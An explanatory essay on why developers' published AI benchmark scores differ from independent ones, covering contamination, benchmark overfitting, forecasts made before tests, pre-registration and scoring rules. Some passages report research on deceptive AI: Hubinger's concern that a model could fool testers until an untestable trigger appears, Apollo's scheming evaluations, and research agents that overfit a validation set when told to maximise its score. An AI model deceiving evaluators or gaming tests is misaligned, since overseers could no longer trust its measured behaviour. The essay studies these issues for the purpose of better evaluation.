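# Gaps between the AI performance developers report or predict and what independent tests measure

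## What is being compared when a developer's figure is set beside an independent one?

Companies that develop AI models usually publish test results with each new release, such as the percentage of a set of mathematics problems that the model solved. They normally run these tests themselves. Universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes test many of the same models, and their results do not always match the company's. The gaps range from about a point to ten or more. The cause may be a different test set-up, test questions that were in the model's training data, or chance. A reader has to know what each figure measured to identify the cause, but people often compare figures that measured different things.

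### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to measuring sticks and standardised tests. GPQA Diamond, one of the simpler ones, has 198 four-option multiple-choice science questions, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. SWE-bench Verified gives the model real programming problems and runs software tests on the code it writes. The reported score is the result a developer publishes for its own model, and the independent score is the result anyone else obtains.

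Those 198 science questions are a sample of a much larger body of questions, and the score matters only if it indicates how well a model would do on the rest. This is why machine learning has a rule against training a system on the data used to test it. In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, the Oxford computer scientist Yarin Gal (2024) gives the example of a system that looks for tumours in brain scans. A flexible enough system can memorise the scans it learned from, score perfectly on them and then fail on the next patient.

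As Gal describes, public competitions often use three sets: a public one for building the system, a private one on which entrants see their scores but not the data, and another private one for the final result. The third is necessary because even learning whether a score improved reveals something about the hidden questions, so an entrant who checks often enough can fit a system to them without ever reading them. A development set contains tasks that a developer may use repeatedly while improving a model or its tools, and a held-out test set contains tasks that the developer can't access until the final measurement.

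Researchers are supposed to use the final test set only once, but those working on language models reuse the same benchmarks for years, as Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) point out in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Moritz Hardt notes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that statisticians wanted test sets locked away, but practitioners put them on the internet. Models now train on vast copies of the internet, so an outsider generally cannot tell what a model had seen before its test. A benchmark called a "test set" may have served a particular developer as a development set, or even as training data.

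The score also depends on the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits a tester uses to run the benchmark. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, compares four public programs for running GPQA Diamond. They word the instructions differently, and their default settings for the randomness of the model's answers range from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and this setting for one open model, the average score moved between 74% and 80%, though with so few questions chance alone could produce that spread. The harness matters much more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the software that operates the agent made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Engineers at Anthropic have also noticed, without measuring it formally, that agents'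 pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly in heavy traffic.

Elicitation means prompting, equipping or further training a model so that a test shows its full ability. Guidelines from METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, separate "spurious" failures, which a tester can easily fix, from real limits with no obvious remedy. If a model finds the right answer but writes it in a form the scoring program cannot read, the failure is spurious, and a tester who fixes it will publish a higher score for the same model. METR also describes a middle group of failures, where the fix works on the task at hand but may worsen performance on others.

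So a percentage describes a model in a particular harness after a certain amount of effort. Release reports often ignore this when they rank a new model against its rivals. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) sampled 40 technical reports on openly downloadable models and found that only 8 reran the competing models under one set-up.

### The gap and its sign

The gap is the developer's figure minus the independent score, in percentage points. Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond provide examples for models released between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5 and Epoch measured 84.5%, a gap of +1.2. The gap was +2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick and −0.2 for DeepSeek R1, where Epoch's score was slightly higher than the developer's. Epoch compared eight models and found no statistically significant difference for any of them.

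A positive gap can arise even when the developer's figure is sound, because the outside tester may have used a poor harness or put less work into elicitation than the developer did.

### Three comparisons

Suppose the developer of an invented model called Heron reports a score of 80% on a public benchmark of science questions. An outside tester runs the same benchmark and gets 78%. The tester then writes new questions of the same kind, aiming for the same difficulty, and gets 66% with the same harness. Before that test, the developer had read a description of the new questions, but not the questions themselves, and had committed to a prediction of 77%.

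| Comparison | Developer's figure | Independent score | Gap | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the same benchmark | 80% (reported) | 78% | +2 | Reproducibility |
| New questions on the same ability | 80% (reported) | 66% | +14 | Generalisation |
| Forecast for the new questions | 77% (predicted) | 66% | +11 | The developer's understanding of its model |

When Heron was rerun on the same questions, only the way of running the test and chance could separate the two scores. The gap was +2, which means that an outsider can get roughly the published result. A headline that Heron "scored 14 points below its maker's claim" would be correct, but most readers would take it to mean that the rerun had failed. Not every model's rerun goes this well. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) examined 12 discussions of benchmark results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and about half concerned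 trouble reproducing published figures, often by people who had followed the official instructions. The sample is small, and people seldom open a discussion to report that everything worked.

A successful rerun does not show whether Heron is good at science, because the tester would also have got the high score if the model had memorised the whole benchmark.

New questions can expose memorisation, but the result is harder to interpret because more has changed. Of Heron's 14-point gap, 2 points had already appeared in the rerun. The other 12 are the difference between the tester's own results, 78% on the old questions and 66% on the new ones. The new questions may be harder, even if the tester didn't intend that. Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by following the original procedure. As the blogger levon003 recounts, the published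 models did worse on the new images but ranked in the same order. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, put the loss at 11 to 14% and attribute most of it to a shift in the data and a small part to overfitting. So a drop about as large as Heron's has happened mostly for reasons other than overfitting. Hardt concludes that model rankings carry over between datasets far better than scores do, though he adds that rankings have become less stable with language models. The tester's next step is to give both sets of questions to other models. If they also lose 12 points, the new questions are probably harder, but if they lose only 2, the problem is with Heron.

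A forecast tests the developer's understanding of the model more than the model itself. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the AI-governance research group GovAI, Alan Chan proposes prediction evaluations, in which someone who has seen a model's results on some tests must predict its results on others without running them (the next section gives the procedure). He reasons that a developer who cannot predict the results of further tests probably cannot predict what the model will do among real users either. Heron's developer expected the model to score 3 points below its reported score on the new questions, but it scored 14 points below.

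This comparison can give a quite different result from the previous one. If the developer had predicted 67%, Heron would still have done much worse on the new questions, but the developer would have expected this. If Heron had instead scored 80% on the new questions against a forecast of 60%, the gap would have been −20 points, because the model generalised very well and the developer had underestimated it.

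A forecast can also fail because the developer misjudged the test. Chan himself observes that results are very sensitive to the set-up, so predicting them well requires understanding the set-up as well as the model. He is not certain that forecasting is worth the effort, since an evaluator could run more tests instead. The evaluator would learn more about Heron that way, but not whether its developer had predicted the result.

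### Three forms of overfitting

Overfitting means adapting a model or its set-up to particular tasks in a way that improves results on those tasks but not on new tasks of the same kind. The word covers several different practices.

The crudest way for a model to score above its ability is to memorise the answers. This can happen through contamination, when test questions or their solutions get into the training data and the model recalls what it should be working out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, on a problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval. The model solved it and then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96% of the benchmark's problems in this way. It scored 100% in the paper's own run, so rerunning the benchmark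 would not have revealed the contamination. When the problems it could recite earned no credit, its score fell to 3.7%. That adjustment is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those problems unaided. Near-duplicates of test items can also cause contamination, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that they can slip past a filter that looks for matching text.

Repeated tuning against one test can raise a model's score even when no test question enters the training data. The developer tries many versions of a model or its prompts on the same benchmark and keeps the best. That version is usually good, but its score also owes a little to luck, which does not carry over to other tests. In a simulation by levon003, the best of 24 set-ups on a 100-item test scored an average of 1.5 points above its true accuracy. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 small models and found that choosing settings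 on the test set instead of separate validation data raised each model type's average score by 0.1 to 2.8 points. The ranking hardly changed as long as every model had the same advantage.

These amounts are modest, but they come from fairly innocent searching. Bertran and colleagues told AI research agents to maximise their validation score by any means and gave them access to the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never accessed. Benchmarks that combine many tasks may be easier to exploit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) demonstrates deliberate attacks on four of them, but leaves open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

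A developer can also train a model for the format of a test without using any of its questions, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls "benchmaxxing". The developer may generate practice tasks that resemble the benchmark, drill the model on the expected form of answer, or guess what the grader rewards. Hardt compares this to cramming, since a weaker student who has prepared for a particular exam may beat a stronger one who has not. His remedy is to give every model the same preparation before the test.

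The usual symptom is a score that falls when someone alters the tasks slightly. On 89 programming tasks with changed requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Memorised solutions would produce such a fall too, and so would alterations that made the tasks harder. A drop by itself seldom identifies its cause, and Heron's 12 points could have come from any of these practices or from none of them. (A later section takes up the evidence that can tell them apart.)

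### Inaccurate without being dishonest

Heron's 80% may be an accurate record of a benchmark run exactly as its developer described, and still be a poor guide to how Heron handles science questions in general. Copies of benchmark questions are widespread on the internet, and a company that gathers training text in bulk can pick them up unintentionally. In levon003's simulation, the best published score also ends up too high, even though each imagined researcher honestly publishes a better result than the last.

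Sometimes the two figures differ only because the testers followed different conventions. *Rollout Cards* (2026) records two published scores for LLaMA-65B, an older model from Meta, that differ by 14.9 points on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because testers often do not publish their prompts and settings.

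There is also doubt about what a single figure should represent. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers developers who use benchmark examples to choose among prompts and then report a result. That result might be the chosen prompt's score on the examples used to choose it, or an estimate of how the prompt will do on new ones. A developer can publish the first in good faith while readers assume it is the second.

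Whether the developer was dishonest depends on what it knew, which neither the rerun nor the new questions measure. The forecast is better evidence of that. If Heron's developer had privately expected 66%, it could have predicted 66% and looked competent. Instead it predicted 77% when a miss would count against it, which is some evidence, though not proof, that it believed the model would do that well.

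## How does a test work when the developer must predict the result first?

Heron's developer read a description of the new questions and wrote down 77%, and only then did the tester run the model. Chan works out a test of this kind for an imagined licensing scheme, in which a regulator must approve certain high-risk models before release. The developer submits its model together with the results of its own tests. The regulator then proceeds as follows:

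1. It builds a new set of test tasks, of the same category as the developer's but with a wider variety of inputs.
2. It puts the developer's staff in a controlled, monitored setting where they cannot run the new tasks on the model.
3. It gives them a detailed description of the tasks.
4. It asks them, task by task, whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
5. The staff hand in their answers.
6. Someone runs the tasks, and the regulator compares the answers with what the model did.

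The test is harder to pass by luck when the developer must predict the result of each task instead of one overall percentage. Suppose Heron solved 66 of 100 new questions, and its developer had picked 66 at random as the ones it would solve. The predicted and measured percentages would match, but on average only about 55 of the 100 predictions would be right. A single percentage is a cruder forecast, but readers can compare it directly with a published score.

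If a developer predicts badly, the regulator might ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or hold the model back until the developer does better in another round. The developer would not automatically lose its licence. Chan also suggests that companies run the procedure internally, where the stakes are low and nobody has much reason to cheat.

### Keeping the answer out of reach

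The procedure is worthless if the developer can run the test first and submit the result as its forecast, and the temptation to do so is greatest when a regulator will act on the outcome. The developer's staff should therefore enter the monitored setting before they see the test description. If they read it at the office, they could write similar questions, try them on Heron and base their forecast on the results.

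Supervision cannot correct for questions that have already leaked, or for a very similar test that the company happens to have built already. In either case, the company's forecast is really a measurement. Chan wants accurate forecasts to come from insight into how the model generalises, so he lists further limits an administrator might impose on information, time, computing power and access to the model. He leaves open how well each would work.

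Limiting information could mean describing the tasks only in general terms, describing only some of them, or supplying fewer of the initial results. With too little information, the developer has to guess what the test is like. If Heron's developer knew only that the test contained "difficult science questions", its 11-point miss might come from misjudging how difficult they were. A very detailed description is also a problem, because the developer's staff may recognise where the questions came from and already know how Heron does on that material.

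A deadline leaves developers less time to build a substitute test, but also less time for careful analysis. A cap on computing power prevents a more compute-intensive workaround, training a similar model and testing that one. The cap has little effect on a company that already has results from an older or smaller related model.

Access to the model is the hardest of these limits to set. Staff who can question Heron freely can try their own tasks, which comes close to running the test. If they cannot use it at all, they have only the initial results and their own theories about the model. Chan warns that the limits must not be so strict that nobody could make an accurate forecast even for a well-understood model. Nobody has worked out how strict that is. A company could investigate this cheaply by varying the time, information or computing power it allows its own staff, and Chan proposes experiments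 of this sort.

The regulator can also spoil the test by choosing the wrong tasks. If the new questions nearly duplicate the old ones, the developer can predict the result correctly by repeating its reported score. Chan suggests varying the inputs, the tools the model may use, the way the environment responds to its actions, or the task itself. For example, a developer that has measured its model's ability to help with some chemical weapons might have to predict the model's ability to help with others. The more the new tasks differ from the old ones, the more a correct prediction shows about how well the developer understands the model, but if they differ too much, developers can only guess.

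A developer can still cheat after submitting its forecast. Chan notes that a developer that runs the final tests itself could adjust the results to match its prediction. It might also keep an embarrassingly wrong forecast from becoming public. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. A developer with that much influence over a prediction evaluation could allow only its accurate forecasts to be published.

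### Hubinger's doubts

Chan credits an earlier discussion of the idea to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. Hubinger raised it mainly to explain why it would not be enough. He was worried that a model might deliberately deceive its testers, a worse problem than inflated scores. Watching such a model's behavior might never reveal the deception, so he wanted to test whether developers understood "what sort of model they got and why they got it". Any method of showing this understanding could count, and the standard would rise as models became more capable.

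He considered three existing techniques as a basis for such a test and found each insufficient. One was to check how well developers can predict their model's behaviour on new tasks. He doubted that success at predicting behaviour on tasks someone can test would carry over to the cases that matter most. A deceptive model might behave well until it saw something no tester can produce, such as the factors of an enormous number.

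Hubinger also thought that a forecaster could succeed without understanding much. Language models learn from web text, so someone very good at guessing how web text continues could often guess what a model would write. The forecaster could also train a similar model and see what it does. When a reader summarised the post as a call to measure how well people predict models' behaviour, Hubinger objected and the reader corrected the summary.

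These doubts matter less when the question is whether to believe a benchmark score, because testers can always write more science questions and check forecasts on the kind of task they care about. If a developer had predicted 66% for Heron because an older related model had scored 66%, it would have shown little insight, but its prediction would still have been right. The doubts matter much more if a regulator takes accurate forecasts as a sign that a model will be safe in situations nobody has tested, and Chan's licensing example is closer to this use.

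Alex Turner (2023), in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, proposed a much stricter test. The developer would receive a random opening, such as half a sentence, and predict the probability the model would assign to particular next tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer could not use other AI systems, including similar models, to make the prediction. Turner withdrew his support for the proposal in March 2024 because he had stopped believing in "deceptive alignment", the danger that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

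*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more optimistic and calls prediction the strongest form of evaluation, but it means predictions based on an account of the mechanism inside the model. In one example, a translation model's handling of gender could depend on a person's profession or on gender directly. Both explanations fit the results already collected, so researchers can decide between them only by testing their different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. A forecast of this kind would meet Hubinger's complaint about prediction without understanding. It also requires far more than predicting a percentage, because the developer must first have an explanation to test.

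### What a forecast adds to a hidden test

In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, launched a programme in which developers volunteer their models and the agency tests them on data it keeps private, which guards against contamination (NIST, 2026). The programme started with three tests and results from one model. Its overview does not mention asking developers to predict their results.

Test scores are just as valid without a forecast, because a forecast does not change what the model does. Heron would get 66% on the new questions either way. But without a forecast, its developer could say afterwards that the new questions were harder than the old ones and that it had expected a drop. This might be true, but nobody could check it, and the reported 80% would not help because it was for different questions.

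A recorded forecast of 77% for these questions rules that explanation out. The developer can still complain that the description was misleading, so the regulator should keep the description on file with the forecast.

Requiring a prediction first also reveals overconfidence, which a score alone cannot show. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) tests AI agents that design computer hardware. In one experiment, an agent must build its own model of how designs will perform, choose a design, and predict how well it will perform before a simulator returns the true result. In 65% of the runs where the prediction could be compared with the result, the agent had overestimated its design.

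The forecasters there are AI agents judging their own work, so the 65% doesn't show how often companies overrate their models. *ArchEval* separately tests whether an agent can predict its chosen design's performance and whether the agent's performance model ranks alternative designs correctly. The same distinction applies to companies. A developer might expect ten points too much from every model it makes and still be able to use its forecasts to choose the best one.

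### Would more tests teach as much?

Chan acknowledges the objection that preparing the tasks and supervising the staff takes time and money, which an evaluator could spend on more tests. If a developer is unsure whether its results will carry over to real use, the straightforward remedy is to test the model more widely. If the additional results also look safe, he grants, the developer may be justified in trusting the model even if some of them were surprising.

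Forecasts and further tests are not really alternatives, because the evaluator runs the new tasks either way. The objection is right that more questions would teach an evaluator more about Heron, but the simplest forecast is an email with a number in it, sent before the run, and skipping it would free up almost no resources for extra tests. Most of the expense is in the supervision, which matters mainly when the developer has a reason to cheat.

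More testing also cannot replace forecasts when other people have to rely on the developer's judgement. Chan points out that the conditions of real use probably vary too much for anyone to test them all. The developer eventually has to use the results it has to judge how the model will behave in conditions it hasn't tested. Its past forecasts are direct evidence of how well it does this.

Chan also worries that people may be generally bad at predicting these results, or all about equally good, and this doubt is harder to answer. Heron's developer, which missed by 11 points, would then look no worse than anyone else, and a regulator would learn little by testing companies one at a time. A few trials would be enough to establish that nobody can predict such results, though that would still be useful to know.

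### Development scores and registered plans

An evaluator can catch some of the same problems without asking for a forecast. METR, formerly ARC Evals, recommends in its 2024 guidelines that evaluators improve the model's prompts, tools and training on a development set, then run the improved model on a separate test set. A much higher score on the development set suggests overfitting, especially if the model also fails in different ways on the two sets.

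METR suggests following this up by testing a version less closely fitted to the development tasks. For example, the tuned version of Heron might score 80% on the development set and 66% on the test set. If a less tuned version scores 74% and 70%, the extra tuning has made Heron worse at new tasks. If the less tuned version scores 62% and 60%, the tuning has improved Heron's score by 6 points on new tasks, compared with 18 points in development. The tuned version shows the same 14-point difference in both cases, so an evaluator cannot tell from the warning alone whether to undo the tuning.

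A gap between the development and test scores can be a sign of overfitting but not of overconfidence, because nobody has forecast that the model will do equally well on the test set. The final report described in the guidelines comes closer to a forecast, since evaluators declare there that they do not think another team could improve much on their result. Ideally, METR would have another team try. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses.

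Pre-registration addresses a different weakness, the freedom to choose what to measure after seeing the results. Researchers in psychology, medicine and economics often deposit a date-stamped analysis plan before they analyse their data, so that readers can compare it with the published analysis. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) adapted this practice to machine learning in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*.

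They illustrate the need for it with attempts to predict how widely people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many, while a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both can publish only the impressive result, which makes the method look better than it is, even if the researcher chose between them before opening the test data.

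The protocol has two forms. Before training a model, the researcher uses the first to state the question, the outcome the model will predict, the inputs, how the data will be divided, the measure of success and the methods to compare against. After training but before the final test, the researcher uses the second to describe the finished method and its settings, say whether anyone has already accessed the test data, and declare any departures from the first form. The researcher does not record an expected score on either form, so the completed forms cannot show whether the result differed from what the researcher expected.

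The protocol could still strengthen Chan's procedure, because a forecast means little until both sides have agreed on how to measure the result. If Heron's developer predicts a score of 77% but the two sides haven't agreed whether the model gets one attempt at each question or five, they can argue indefinitely over whether a different score means the prediction was wrong.

Hofman and colleagues tried the forms on six doctoral students. In 90-minute sessions, each student used a 2016 survey of American school pupils to build a model that predicts depression in teenagers. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to exact choices. One student had registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the average, and kept to it because of the form even after deciding that the most common answer would be better.

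At the end, the researchers asked the students what they would do if the test result were lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described going back to the test data, for instance after adjusting the model's settings, which would make the final score too optimistic unless they reported doing so. They had already used a protocol meant to prevent this. Five of the six students still saw value in the protocol.

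The study had six students, relied on a hypothetical question and had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the forms reduce overfitting. It does suggest that people who mean no harm reuse test data quite readily. A researcher could also lie on the form about having seen the data. Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the study, concedes in her blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that "it's still an honor system". Chan's monitored setting is meant to rely less on honesty, but it covers only what happens after the staff arrive.

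### Use in 2025 and 2026

No laboratory, regulator or outside evaluator appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 in which a developer recorded its forecasts under supervision before anyone ran the tasks. Some companies may have tried this privately. Support has grown instead for the more modest idea of registering the plan for an evaluation.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluation into six phases and has the evaluator deposit a time-stamped plan after the third, before collecting any data. The final report must explain every departure from the plan. None of the listed steps requires a developer to commit to a score. The protocol does address evaluators who run the study first and register the "plan" afterwards, which a time stamp alone would not reveal. If an oversight body can demand even small changes to the plan, an evaluator who has already finished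 the work will struggle to comply.

Two of the protocol's authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, but that does not mean the office has adopted it. Carro and colleagues also report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in 2024 that it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality. This also applies to the institute's plans for its tests, not to developers' predictions.

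Registered plans seem to be rare in published benchmark work. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published information on 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models. According to *PRML* (2026), a funding pitch on Manifund, the system's pre-registration field was empty for practically all of the benchmarks. The pitch seeks money for a time-stamping tool, so its writer has an interest in pre-registration being rare. The system also leaves most commitments made before a run to separate registries, so an empty field does not prove that nobody made one. *Evaluation Cards* itself reports that for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party has published a result. This is a bigger obstacle to checking forecasts, because even if every developer published one, there would usually be no independent score to compare it with.

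The tool described in the *PRML* pitch shows how a developer could make a forecast hard to alter without revealing it early. The user writes the test's details and the pass mark into a small file, and a program computes a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. An independent service stamps the code with the time. Anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it is the original. The tool was made for pass marks, but it would also work for a predicted score. The timestamp proves only that the file existed at that time. The *PRML* pitch acknowledges that the tool cannot yet tie the file to evidence from the run. A developer could therefore, in principle, test its model privately, record the result as a "forecast" and have it stamped.

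Apollo Research checked in retrospect how well its early test results predicted later ones. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Apollo had tested whether models could reason about themselves and about what others believe, hoping that these tests would give early warning of scheming. The results only weakly predicted those of its later tests for scheming itself. Apollo presents this as a small piece of evidence, since both sets of tests had flaws, and it had not committed to a forecast beforehand.

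## What counts as a good prediction, and can developers make one?

Heron's developer predicted 77% and the model scored 66%. Whether that is a bad miss depends on the rule the regulator uses to grade forecasts and on how close anyone else could have come. A developer that knows the rule before the test will choose its forecast to suit that rule.

### Yes-or-no predictions

When a developer predicts whether a model will pass each task, the simplest score is the percentage of predictions that were correct. Chan treats a score close to 50% as little better than chance. Coin flips would be right about half the time, but it is easy to do better. If a model passes 80% of the tasks, someone who predicts a pass every time scores 80% without knowing anything about the tasks. A developer that scored 70% would look well above chance by Chan's standard, but it would have scored higher by predicting a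 pass every time.

Heron solved 66 of its 100 new questions, so a developer who predicted a pass on every question would be right 66 times. A developer who predicted passes on 66 questions chosen at random, and failures on the rest, could expect to be right about 55 times. The fair baseline is the share of whichever outcome is more common, pass or fail. A regulator that wanted 50% to mean chance could run the tasks privately beforehand and keep equal numbers of passes and failures, but the model's overall score would then be meaningless because the selection would fix it at 50%.

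Yes-or-no answers also omit how confident the developer is. A developer that is 51% sure of a pass and one that is 99% sure both answer "yes" and get the same score.

### Probabilities and the Brier score

The alternative is to ask for a probability on each task. The usual mark is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0:

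Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and higher is worse. Suppose the developer believes that Heron will solve a question with probability p, but states q. If Heron passes, the penalty is (1 − q)², and if it fails, the penalty is q². The penalty the developer should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) comes from the developer's real uncertainty and doesn't depend on q. The other term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the developer does best by stating what it believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

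Some rules that look sensible are not proper. The table compares the Brier penalty with the unsquared difference for a developer that believes a pass is 70% likely.

| Stated probability | Expected squared penalty | Expected unsquared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the unsquared rule, the developer gains by claiming to be certain. A regulator that used it would be training developers to exaggerate.

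Brier scores are hard to compare between models. A forecaster who gives every question the model's true average success rate scores 0.16 if that rate is 80%, 0.25 if it is 50% and about 0.05 if it is 95%. A Brier score of 0.15 is therefore slightly better than this method for the 80% model, much better for the 50% model and much worse for the 95% model. For this reason, *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that predict models' results, also uses an adjusted version by the statistician Robert Winkler. It gives 1 to a perfect forecaster, 0 to one who always states the model's average, and a negative number to anyone who does worse than that.

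A forecaster can also get a low Brier score on a weak model. In an invented example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, one system is right 66% of the time and its forecaster has a Brier score of 0.132, while another is right only 50% of the time but its forecaster scores 0.029. The weaker system is much easier to predict, which makes it the safer choice for some uses.

The Brier score is poor at detecting overconfidence about the total. If Heron's developer had stated 77% for every question, its score would have been 0.236. Stating 66% for every question would have given 0.224. An 11-point miss on the total therefore worsens the score by only 0.012, and a developer could offset that several times over by being slightly better at telling hard questions from easy ones. A regulator interested in both abilities should score predictions of the total separately.

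### Predicting a percentage

A single-number prediction can be marked by subtracting it from the result, but it can be unclear what the number stands for. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the test runs smoothly and Heron scores 80%, and a 30% chance that the scoring program often misreads Heron's answers and Heron scores 50%. The mean of the developer's forecast is 71% and the median is 80%. The developer could honestly give either number if asked for "your prediction".

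The scoring rule determines which number a developer should predict. With squared error, the best answer is the mean, and with absolute error (the size of the miss, ignoring its direction), it is the median. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that an evaluator must therefore decide in advance either to announce the rule or to name the quantity it wants and use a rule that fits.

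He shows what happens otherwise with a simulated asset price that is usually low and occasionally jumps. A "statistician" knows exactly how the simulation works and forecasts the mean each day. A "pessimist" knows nothing and always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) because the price on a typical day is far below the mean. If the statistician had known that forecasts would be scored by absolute error, she could have forecast the median and scored 0.86.

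Benchmark scores are seldom as lopsided as that, so the mean and median will be close for most forecasts. They diverge when the developer thinks the harness might break, which is fairly common with agents.

### Heavier penalties for predicting too low

A regulator may care more about errors in one direction than the other. If a test measures how much a model can help with cyberattacks, a developer that underestimates the score may release a model that is more dangerous than anyone expected. Chan suggests that a regulator could penalise underestimates more heavily, but warns that developers would then have a strong incentive to overestimate.

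The size of that incentive is easy to work out. Let each point of overestimate cost 1 and each point of underestimate cost k. Imagine the developer considering whether to raise its forecast by one more point. If the result lands below the forecast, the extra point costs 1. If the result lands above, the extra point saves k. Writing F for the probability that the result lands below, the raise is worth making as long as k(1 − F) is greater than F. The developer should stop when

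F = k(1 − F), which gives F = k/(k + 1)

The best forecast is therefore the k/(k + 1) quantile of the developer's belief, a standard result that Gneiting sets out for quantiles in general. This is the median when k = 1 and the 75th percentile when k = 3, which the developer thinks the result has only a one-in-four chance of exceeding.

Suppose Heron's developer thought the model was equally likely to score above or below 77% and had a one-in-four chance of beating 81%. Under a threefold penalty for predicting too low, it would submit 81%, and its miss would grow from 11 points to 15 although its beliefs had not changed. With yes-or-no answers and the same penalty, it should write "yes" for any task that it thinks the model has more than a 25% chance of passing. Both answers are honest, but they are cautious because the regulator asked for caution, and it would be a mistake to read them as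 the developer's best guess.

Chan offers two remedies. One is to grade the reasoning behind a forecast as well as the forecast itself, so that a number backed by vague or faulty reasoning scores lower than the same number backed by a good argument. This would penalize a developer that predicts 95% for everything and cannot say why. It would work less well against a developer that can write a plausible justification for almost any percentage, because graders can hardly tell good reasons from bad if nobody yet knows which reasons lead to accurate forecasts. Graders could judge more reliably if the developer had to name the kinds of question it expected the model to fail, since they could check that against the results.

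The other remedy is to penalise developers that overestimate consistently across several tests. But if underestimates are penalised three times as heavily as overestimates, a developer with perfectly accurate beliefs will submit forecasts that turn out too high three times out of four, or about fifteen times in twenty. A regulator that punished this pattern would be penalising developers for responding to the incentive it had created. It could reasonably worry about nineteen overestimates in twenty, or about overestimates far larger than the developer's stated uncertainty.

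It may be simpler to penalize overestimates and underestimates equally, ask for the median, and let the regulator add its own safety margin when it decides about release. If the regulator wants a cautious figure from the developer, it can explicitly ask for the 75th percentile. Either way, readers would know what the number meant. For a benchmark that helps to sell a model, such as Heron's science questions, the worry is instead that the developer will predict too high a score. A threefold penalty on overestimates would encourage the developer to report its 25th percentile.

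### The informed outsider

Chan proposes comparing a developer's predictions with those of a control group of independent people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. This is a harder standard to beat than random guessing. A developer that predicts worse than the control group probably has a weak grasp of how its results carry over to new tests.

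Beating a constant "yes" shows that a forecaster can tell which questions are harder, but anyone who reads the questions may be able to do that to some extent. Beating outsiders who have read the same description is better evidence that the developer knows something about this particular model. How much better depends on what else the outsiders know. People who know Heron's size but not its reported 80% would be easy to beat, so a stricter comparison would give outsiders all the public information, including the old scores.

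The simplest way for an outsider to predict a single percentage is to repeat the last published score. That forecast would have missed Heron's result by 14 points, so the developer's forecast, which missed by 11, was slightly better. An outsider who remembered that image models lost accuracy when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set might have subtracted a rough ten points and predicted 70%, which would have missed by only 4.

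Most experimental evidence on how well people predict AI performance concerns outsiders, or AI models standing in for them, rather than developers.

### Predicting from smaller models

The best-known forecast by a developer is OpenAI's prediction of how well GPT-4 would write short programs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way, using at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and measured how often each one solved the problems in HumanEval. The average logarithm of the pass rate followed a smooth curve as computing power grew. OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's size and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information available before that training began.

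The report left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It plots the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

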